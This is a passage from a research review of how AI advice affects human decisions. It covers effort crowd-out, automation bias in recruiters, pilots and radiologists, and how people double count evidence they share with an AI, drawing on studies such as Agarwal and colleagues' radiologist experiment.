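| Payoff minus cost | | 120 | 300 |

The AI saves 14 severely ill patients whom the doctor would have missed and spares nine patients a harmful treatment. But 133 low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them, and the payoff from the doctor's decisions falls by 17.6%. This happens even though the AI makes no errors and the doctor knows exactly how good it is. Without the AI, she investigates mainly because of the severely ill patients, but her investigations also find low-risk patients worth treating. Once the AI handles the severe cases, investigating the rest is no longer worth her effort.

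Whether this AI is harmful depends on whether her effort counts. On the model's single scale, she saves 244 units of effort and her patients lose 64 units of benefit, so the total improves, though patients might not accept that exchange. Hosiasson and Good's guarantee does not apply here, because the AI's output takes no effort to get but the follow-up does. When effort is measured using entropy, advice still never lowers the payoff minus effort. Chen and colleagues give an example with another effort formula in which advice does lower it.

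### When attention moves to routine cases

Advice can also redirect a search without stopping it. In another example from the same paper, someone sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct label is worth 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one. Each urgent category makes up 12.7% of cases, and the routine category makes up 62%. Information is very hard to obtain (λ is 100), so even the best strategy is inaccurate.

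Without an AI, she ignores the routine category and tries to tell the three urgent ones apart. She labels 40% of urgent cases correctly, compared with 33% by guessing, and gets every routine case wrong. An AI then sorts the cases into two groups. In the larger group, which contains 80% of cases, the chance that a case is routine rises from 62% to 70%. In the smaller group, it falls to 30%.

That small rise makes "routine" worth considering. In the larger group she now calls 85% of cases routine and has only a 7% chance of labeling an urgent case there correctly. Overall, the share of urgent cases she labels correctly falls from 40% to 19%, while the share of routine cases rises from 0 to 77%. The total payoff falls by only 0.6%. A manager who counted correct labels across all cases would see them rise from 15% to 55%, so Chen and colleagues recommend auditing accuracy separately for each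 category.

With entropy costs, advice can lower the payoff in a labelling task only if some categories matter more than others, and never if there are only three categories. These limits don't apply to the treatment example, because the doctor has three kinds of patient but only two actions.

More informative advice can lower the payoff. Whenever some advice lowers the payoff, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which the payoff first falls and then rises. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower the payoff, because a person who struggles to interpret it may ignore it and keep investigating.

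These results show what can happen to a person who searches optimally and knows how accurate the AI is. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples to produce the harm, and the theory does not establish how often real cases resemble these examples.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job and pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications described real people from an international survey that had measured their mathematical skills, so he could score every decision. Each page showed the candidate's name and buttons that revealed sections of the CV, and the software recorded clicks and time.

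He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right in about 75%, 85% and nearly 100% of cases. The instructions gave these accuracy rates. Recruiters first judged four applications alone, and those with an AI then judged eight with its help. They all got feedback after each of these decisions. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

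| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led recruiters to "fall asleep at the wheel", but the evidence that it made their decisions worse is weak. Between the 75% and 85% groups, the difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

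The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't show effort crowd-out in the usual sense. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. Clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, so recruiters seem to have opened about as much of each CV whichever AI they had. Those with the 75% AI may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe it.

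Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. The recruiters' behavior looks more like automation neglect than automation bias. The 85% AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points, so they lost accuracy by overriding it too often. Even recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it in about 15% of cases, and they were wrong every time. Recruiters with a lot of hiring experience gained 10.9 percentage points from the perfect AI, while the others gained 16.8.

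Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said that the 85% AI performed "very well" and the 75% AI only "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. Looking further also probably gave recruiters little information that the AIs lacked, because software engineers had built both imperfect AIs from the same survey that supplied the CVs. A test of whether AI advice makes people miss valuable cues needs a task in which the unread material contains such cues.

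### Missed events and unchecked instructions

In a simulator, an experimenter can make an aid fail while the instruments still show the correct information. The omission errors in Skitka's flight task suggest that students with an aid had stopped monitoring their gauges. The commission errors are harder to explain, because error counts alone can't show whether a student who followed a wrong instruction skipped the gauges or read them and trusted the aid anyway.

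Interviews can't show which cues people used if people misremember what they saw. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights where automated systems sometimes failed. When later explaining their decisions, the pilots tended to recall confirming cues that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

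In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could open the readings that would confirm or contradict it. The researchers compared the readings participants opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not always enough.

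Incomplete checking did not explain every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, concluded that people follow a wrong diagnosis in three ways. Suppose an aid reports a leaking valve and a pressure reading shows the valve is sound. An operator might never open the reading. She might open it, notice the conflict and decide to trust the aid over the reading. Or she might look at the reading without taking in what it means, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

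The models of costly search fit only an operator who never opens the pressure reading. In all three cases the reading no longer affects her decision, but a reminder to check it would help only if she hadn't looked. If she knowingly sided with the aid, she may need better information about when the aid fails.

Medical studies find large commission errors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The mammogram was on the screen throughout, but the accuracy figures don't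 show how thoroughly the radiologists examined it.

### What happens to unmarked targets

Many AI systems that analyze images also mark where to look. A mark can help people find what it points to, but it may make them less likely to find anything else.

Researchers studied this with military displays before modern AI existed. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search a simulated landscape for targets, some of which the display pointed out. The cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

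Radiologists had a similar problem with computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Zheng, Ganott and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-Assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, had seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with marks of varying quality. Accurate marks improved detection, but marks that missed many abnormalities and raised many false alarms made it worse, including in unmarked areas.

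Radiologists can overlook unexpected things even without software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The final scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who ran the experiment, reported that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Because some misses would happen anyway, studies of how software marks affect what radiologists overlook need a comparison without the marks.

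Recent eye-tracking studies conflict on whether AI marks narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both alone and with a commercial AI system. With the AI, the area they fixated on fell from 11.1% of the breast to 9.5%, and time spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time barely changed. They also got better overall at telling cancer from normal tissue, with the area under the curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

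On average, these radiologists looked at less of the image and did better. This is consistent with the AI harmlessly replacing part of their search, if it had already examined the tissue they skipped. But the averages combine cancers the AI detected with any it missed, so they can't show whether the narrower search made radiologists less likely to find the missed ones.

In a small study of chest X-rays, by contrast, correct marks led radiologists to search more of the image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 images with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer than without a box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered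 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area.

The study included 12 images that had a lesion but no box. One radiologist was right about eight of them when reading without boxes, but only two when boxes were in use. The other two did slightly better when boxes were in use, getting eight right instead of seven and seven instead of five. The radiologist who did worse was also the fastest reader and went along with the boxes, or their absence, in 94.6% of all cases. Three readers and 12 images are too few to estimate a typical effect, and all three read the images with boxes first. But their results varied enough that an average over many radiologists could hide a few who assume that an image without a box has no lesion.

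A University of Nottingham study, which selected many cancers its AI had missed, found a larger drop. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% (about ten cancers) alone to 39% (five or six) with the AI.

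Wrong marks on healthy tissue did not have the same effect. In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared patients more often than they had alone (39% compared with 21%). The tool printed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one normal case with scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers may therefore have treated a weak mark as evidence against cancer, much as they seem to have treated a missing one.

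The study deliberately included a high proportion of cancers the AI had missed (14 of 40), so the results give little indication of how many cancers a screening programme would lose overall. Everyone also read without the AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, but neither seems likely to explain why performance fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI missed and improved on false alarms.

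The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers the AI missed, they made about 6% fewer fixations per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). AuntMinnie also reports that their fixations on these cases shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives the same two figures for false alarms instead.

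AuntMinnie's headline summary treats these changes as a sign of reduced scrutiny, but they are small compared with the loss of nearly half of the cancers that readers had caught alone. Many readers may have looked at an unmarked cancer, found it slightly suspicious and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. They may also have searched as actively as before but in other parts of the breast, which a count of fixations per second would not detect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether and for how long each reader looked at the unmarked cancers that they caught alone but missed with the AI.

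## When the AI and the person rely on the same evidence

Even a person who reads everything has to combine her own judgement with the AI's estimate. How much the estimate can improve her decision depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how much of the AI's evidence she already has. An AI that reads X-rays as well as a specialist may help a general practitioner a great deal but the specialist hardly at all.

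### What an AI adds to what a person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses this difference using the value of information, v(S), which is how far a signal S lowers an ideal reasoner's expected loss, such as squared error or the harm from wrong diagnoses. The *marginal value* of the AI's signal A to a person who already has the information H is

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

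where v(A, H) is the value of having both. These values assume ideal use, so v(A|H) is the most that the AI could add to this person's decisions on average. An AI's benchmark score reflects v(A) instead, which is its value to someone with no other information.

The AI's signal and the person's information are *informational substitutes* if v(A|H) is less than v(A), and *informational complements* if it is greater. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, a 2021 paper on combining experts' estimates, describes an extreme case of each. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same coin toss and someone wants to know the result. Once Alice has reported it, Bob's report adds nothing. If they instead see separate tosses and the question is whether the two coins match, neither report alone improves on guessing, but together they give the answer.

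*A Bayesian Framework* also gives a medical example of complements, in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, using independent evidence. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither flag justifies treatment alone, so each is useful only with the other. Among a million patients, treating those flagged by both would mean treating 490 who are ill and about 100 who are healthy.

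The same flags become substitutes if the doctor is deciding whether to order a cheap blood test that is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above 1%. One flag is then enough to justify the test, and the AI's flags are worth less than a fifth as much to a doctor who has her own as to someone who has none. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a more abstract example of two signals that switch between substitutes and complements when the payoffs change.

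Guo and colleagues ran a house-price experiment with two equally accurate AIs, one using six features and the other four. Ideal use of the six-feature AI could have reduced the error by 4.61 percentage points beyond what people's own guesses allowed, compared with 2.00 points for the four-feature AI. Guo and colleagues also compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests as the outcome. Every model provided information that the reports lacked, and vice versa.

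Adding sources helps less when their errors are correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* found that the value of each further source can then fall very rapidly. For example, if estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five is about as accurate as 1.7 independent estimates, and adding more can never make it more accurate than two independent estimates.

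### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, so the prior odds of illness are 1 to 1. A feature on the X-ray is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A radiologist who sees it should put the odds of illness at 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. An AI that has used only this feature also gives 80%. The AI's output adds no information for her, because she could have predicted it from what she had already seen.

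If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. This error is *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the AI's prediction and one's own judgement as independent when they rest partly on the same facts. Economists have mostly studied a special case, *correlation neglect*, in which people overlook a correlation between signals.

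Going from 80% to 94% would change her decision if she operates only above 90%. Double counting can also make the X-ray outweigh her other information. Suppose the patient's history makes disease less likely and should divide the odds by six. The correct probability is then 40% (odds of 4 to 6), but double counting the X-ray gives 73% (16 to 6). Reminding her to consider the history would not fix this mistake, because she has already given it the correct likelihood ratio.

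### An update in the wrong direction

A person who treats overlapping evidence as independent can even raise an estimate that she should lower. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and for one patient the person estimates a 60% chance and the AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate is above the base rate, so by itself it is evidence of disease. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.86. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies her own odds of 1.5 by 3.86 and reaches about 85%.

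The table gives one set of 1,000 patients in which both estimates are well calibrated but this calculation is badly wrong.

| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Person's estimate is 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| AI's estimate is 30% | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Both of these estimates | 6 | 12 | 33% |

Of the 100 patients to whom the person gives a 60% chance of being ill, 60 are ill and 40 are healthy. The AI gives a 30% chance to 6 of the ill patients (10%) and 12 of the healthy ones (30%). An AI estimate of 30% is therefore three times as common among the healthy patients, so she should divide her odds of 1.5 by three. This gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of about 33%.

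This could happen if both had examined the same shadow on an X-ray and the AI was better at telling dangerous shadows from harmless ones. Among patients with a shadow, the AI would usually give ill patients a probability well above 30%, so 30% would be reassuring. If the AI had used everything the person knew and more, the right answer would be exactly 30%.

When people estimate a quantity, the best answer can lie outside the range of the two estimates. Suppose two estimates of a hospital stay are 100 and 130 hours, their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20 hours, and the correlation between the errors is 0.8. The most accurate weighted average gives the first estimate a weight of 4/3 and the second a weight of −1/3, which gives 90 hours. When both estimates are too high, the less precise one tends to be further off, so the higher second estimate suggests that the first is also too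 high.

In general, the less precise estimate gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) gives this condition and cautions that the correlation must be known accurately in that case. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that estimating weights from a limited record of past errors makes the combined forecast less precise. A doctor who has seen an AI's estimates for only a few dozen patients is unlikely to know the correlation well enough to use a negative weight.

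### A model of overlap

*Combining Overlapping Information* analysed how to combine experts who share information long before current AI systems existed. *A Bayesian Framework*, from February 2026, applies a similar idea to a person with an AI. In its main model, the person estimates a quantity from many equally informative cues whose errors are independent. She averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The *information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that she already has:

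λ = cues that both have / cues that the AI has

The model measures capability by *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the error. A source with twice as many cues has twice the precision.

For squared error and some other common losses, the paper proves that

improvement from advice = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

With squared error, the behavioural penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the one an ideal reasoner would give with the same information. Advice makes her answers less accurate when this penalty exceeds the AI's marginal value.

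The model then assumes correlation neglect. The person knows how precise the AI is but treats all of its cues as new, so her expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

Here τ₀ is the precision of what she knew before seeing any cues, τH is the precision of her own cues, and τA is the precision of the AI's cues. The first term is the error she would have if all the AI's cues were new to her, and the second is the error added by the overlap.

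The results follow three patterns, and the table gives an example of each for a person whose cues are as precise as their prior knowledge. The numbers are the AI's precision divided by the precision of the person's cues.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.4) | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| Middle (0.6) | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
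| High (0.8) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps her if at least half of its cues are new to her. With fewer new cues, a weak AI adds too little information to make up for the double counting. When overlap is high (0.75 or more in this example), any AI strong enough to help her is more accurate alone than she is with its help. This threshold moves towards 1 when her own cues are much more precise than her prior knowledge.

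The model's error formula implies that correlation neglect can raise the person's expected squared error by at most one-eighth above what it would be without the AI. At an overlap of 0.6, the increase is always less than 1%. Larger losses must therefore involve something else, such as an AI whose accuracy she overestimates or cues that she stops reading.

### Why automation eventually wins in the model

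If overlap stays constant while the AI gains cues, the number of cues they share also grows. At an overlap of 0.6, the AI has every cue the person has once its precision reaches 1.67 times hers. She should then copy its answer, which has an expected squared error of 0.375. Instead, she averages in her own answer as if it were new evidence, which raises the error to 0.42.

The AI alone starts to outperform the pair before that point because she keeps double counting the evidence they share as the AI improves. An ideal reasoner using the AI would never do worse than the AI alone, so this reason for replacing her would disappear if she learned to allow for the overlap. The paper describes automation as "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

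This conclusion also requires the AI to have enough cues to reach the threshold. The paper allows for cues that no AI can access, such as what a doctor observes at the bedside. Suppose overlap is 0.4 and the AI's precision is 1.2 times the person's once it has used every cue available to it. About half of the person's information is then private. Her error with the AI is 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the AI alone and 0.50 for her alone. Automation never outperforms assistance in this case, even though she never learns, unless the AI gains access to new kinds of information. The model also compares averages for a whole task, so it cannot be used to identify which individual cases an organisation should automate.

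### An experiment on correlation neglect

The evidence that people neglect correlations comes partly from an experiment without AI. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three.

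In one task, four computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these estimates. The group with correlated information saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each number after the first is the average of 12 and one of the other estimates. Averaging these numbers gives 9.88, because it counts the first estimate too heavily. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so the mistake helped in this task, but over all ten tasks the second group earned about €2.70 less, almost half of the average performance pay. The groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks.

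On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the correlation and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68 when the information was correlated and 0.05 when it was not. Most participants scored near 0 or near 1, so the averages combine people who corrected for the correlation with people who ignored it. Tripling the payment made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce how much they ignored the correlation.

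Participants could generally do the arithmetic. With two computers and two messages, the neglect disappeared, although this version was very easy because one message was the right answer. With the same two computers but more messages, neglect returned, even though the calculation was no harder. When participants switched between correlated and uncorrelated tasks and had to pay attention to which was which, average neglect fell from 0.54 to 0.29.

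The effect was smaller in two other versions of the main task with slightly different procedures, for which Enke and Zimmermann report medians of 0.24 and 0.39. In a separate market experiment, participants learned the true answer after every round but improved little, if at all, which partly supports the assumption that people do not learn.

Participants knew exactly how the computers produced each number, whereas a doctor may not know which parts of a patient's record an AI used, so overlap could be harder for her to notice. Unlike a doctor, participants also had no judgement of their own to defend. People often give advice too little weight, which can partly cancel out double counting. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists both underweighted advice and double counted evidence.

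### Does overlap stay stable as AI improves?

In the February model, overlap is a property of the task because an AI that improves by drawing more cues at random from the same accessible pool gains new and repeated cues in constant proportions. According to the paper, overlap can still change if the AI gets new kinds of data or people change what they look at.

Suppose a doctor has 20 cues and an AI has 10, five of which she also has. Developers then double the AI's cues to 20, which makes it as accurate as she is. The table shows three ways this might happen under the model. Her expected squared error without the AI is 0.50.

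| AI | Overlap | AI alone | Ideal doctor with AI | Doctor who neglects correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 50% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| New AI, ten cues at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| New AI, ten cues she already has | 75% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| New AI, ten cues she lacks | 25% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

All three new AIs are equally accurate on their own. If the developers added notes that the doctor had already read, an ideal doctor would gain nothing from the upgrade, and a doctor who ignored the correlation between the AI's judgment and her own would lose everything she had gained from the old AI. If the developers instead added a scan she had not seen, her error would fall considerably. The overlap in evidence could also shrink if she stopped reading the notes herself, but that would make her less accurate without improving the AI.

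The same research group tested parts of the model later in 2026, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

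The estimated overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's was 0.071 for GPT-4o, the stronger model, and 0.127 for Llama, a statistically significant difference. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Because the two models came from different companies, comparing them doesn't directly test whether overlap changes as one AI improves. The estimates are also based on how closely workers' confidence and the AI's accuracy varied together across questions, so they could be too high if some questions were hard for both for unrelated reasons.

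Kong and colleagues' results also contradict complete correlation neglect, the assumption that people treat the AI's evidence as entirely independent but otherwise give it the right weight. Overlap was too low for them to estimate how much of it workers noticed. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it should get under the model. Some of this apparent distrust may reflect missing information, because workers saw a single response to each question, while the researchers measured the AI's evidence by its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts.

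Their revised model, which covers yes-or-no decisions with equal prior odds, allows for such distrust. With complete correlation neglect, a weak AI can make a person's decisions worse only if overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight she gives the AI relative to the recommended weight. At the estimated β, that threshold is about 86%, far higher than any overlap they measured. Distrust protects people from double counting, but it also means that the AI alone outperforms the person with AI at a lower level of AI capability. The high-overlap pattern almost disappears in this model, since for any overlap below 100%, the person with AI is the best option over some range of AI capability.

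Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4%. Those with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama alone (78.7%). A simulated rule that resolved disagreements using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Workers could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule did not take into account.

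## How radiologists weigh an AI prediction against their own reading

Agarwal and colleagues tested how experts combine their own evidence with an AI's in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They collected the radiologists' estimates with and without an AI prediction, which let them compare the radiologists' behavior with an ideal reasoner's.

### The experiment

The radiologists diagnosed patients from 324 past records at Stanford University's hospital. The researchers showed them a chest X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

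The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each disease or abnormality on a list. It used only the image, and the radiologists had to show that they understood this before they could start. The patient history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described the symptoms in detail, while others were just the word "Trauma".

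For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The researchers used three designs because each has a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Procedure |
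|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with no patient seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each seen in all four conditions over four sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, each seen first without the AI and then with it |

In the first design, radiologists could not remember a patient from an earlier reading, but the researchers could not measure how the AI changed a given radiologist's estimate for a given patient. They could measure this in the second design, which left at least two weeks between sessions for memories to fade. The gap seems to have worked, because an AI prediction from an earlier session did not pull later estimates towards it. The third design did not require radiologists to forget the AI's prediction, but a second reading may have differed from the first for reasons unrelated to the AI.

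Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading all 324 X-rays with the clinical histories. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. A radiologist's error was the absolute difference between the probability she gave and the reference answer (1 for present, 0 for absent), so saying 30% when the finding was absent gave an error of 0.30.

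### Why better predictions did not help

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's prediction lacked.

Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18%. But their average error, which was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, rose by 0.003, a statistically insignificant change. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 0.009, or 4%.

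The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It improved accuracy when it gave a probability below 20%, and reduced accuracy when it gave one between about 20% and 60%. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. An ideal reasoner would not expect any of these predictions to reduce their accuracy, so the radiologists must have misjudged what the predictions meant or combined them incorrectly with their own evidence.

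### The updating equation

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)

The left side is the radiologist's estimate after she sees the AI's prediction. The last term is her estimate from the X-ray and any patient history. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction points to the finding. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so b weights the AI's information and d weights her own.

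The equation is Bayes' rule if the weights b and d are both 1 and the ratio is correct. A radiologist ignores the AI if b = 0 and her own reading if d = 0. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger.

The correct ratio is the one for patients whose X-rays and histories resemble this patient's. A radiologist who instead uses the ratio for patients in general shows signal dependence neglect.

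### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever she thinks the probability of disease is above one-third (odds of 0.5). This is the right threshold if a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, which is about the median ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations. She estimates a 20% probability (odds of 0.25) from her own reading, so without the AI she would not recommend follow-up.

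The table shows what happens if she uses the correct ratio but gives the AI half the weight it should have (b = 0.5, d = 1), so she multiplies her odds by the square root of the ratio.

| Correct ratio for the AI | Ideal estimate | Her estimate | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 69% | 43% | follow-up, which is correct |
| 3 | 43% | 30% | no follow-up, as without the AI |

In the second row, the radiologist misses a benefit but does no worse than she would alone. Her estimate always moves in the right direction but not far enough, so it can cross the threshold only if the full update would also cross it. Whenever the AI changes her decision, she therefore switches to the better option, given the information available. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any b below 1, provided that d is exactly 1. With b above 1, she could cross the threshold when she should not.

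Dependence neglect can make a radiologist move her estimate in the wrong direction, even if she gives the AI's prediction only half weight. Suppose her own estimate that a patient is ill is 30%. Overall, the AI's prediction is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, but among patients whose X-rays look like this one, it is half as common in the ill as in the healthy. She should lower her estimate to 18%. If she instead uses the overall ratio of 3 at half weight, she raises it to 43% and recommends follow-up that the patient probably doesn't need.

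### The estimated weights

The researchers estimated b and d from 11,420 pairs of estimates, each from one radiologist judging one patient with and without the AI. They used a machine-learning model to estimate the correct likelihood ratios from the AI's predictions, the radiologists' unaided estimates and the specialists' answers. They also used other radiologists' readings of each patient to correct for random variation in the estimates.

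They compared three versions of the equation. A lower misfit score means that the version is more consistent with the data.

| How radiologists treat the AI's prediction | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.23 | 0.99 | 29.4 |
| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.49 | 1.02 | 28.4 |

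The first version fits far better than the others. To see what its weights mean, take a radiologist who is at 50% and sees an AI prediction with a ratio of 6. If the two sources really were independent, she should go to 86%. With b at 0.26, she goes to about 61%. (The estimated equation also includes a constant, which this example leaves out.)

The first version also reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Underweighting the prediction can't explain a change in the wrong direction, because it would only make the change too small.

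Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how the general ratio compared with the correct one. The two ratios pointed in opposite directions in 21.5% of readings, where the AI increased the average error by 0.043. In another 24.7%, they pointed in the same direction and the general ratio did not overstate the AI's new information, and the error fell by 0.111. In the remaining 53.8%, the general ratio pointed in the right direction but overstated the new information, and the error rose by 0.033. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel out, consistent with the lack of an average effect.

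The evidence that radiologists treated the AI prediction as independent of their own reading is stronger than the evidence that they favoured their own reading. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often the specialists found disease, the weight on the AI prediction (b) rose to 0.59 and the weight on the radiologists' own reading (d) fell to 0.62, so the two were nearly equal. The version of the model that assumes independence still fitted best, though not clearly so for the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

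### Did the radiologists drop any cues?

The radiologists kept using their own reading when they saw the AI's prediction, but they combined the two incorrectly. The weight they gave their own reading, d, was 0.87, and it would have been close to zero if they had abandoned that reading. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient with the AI than without it, so there is no sign that the AI reduced their effort.

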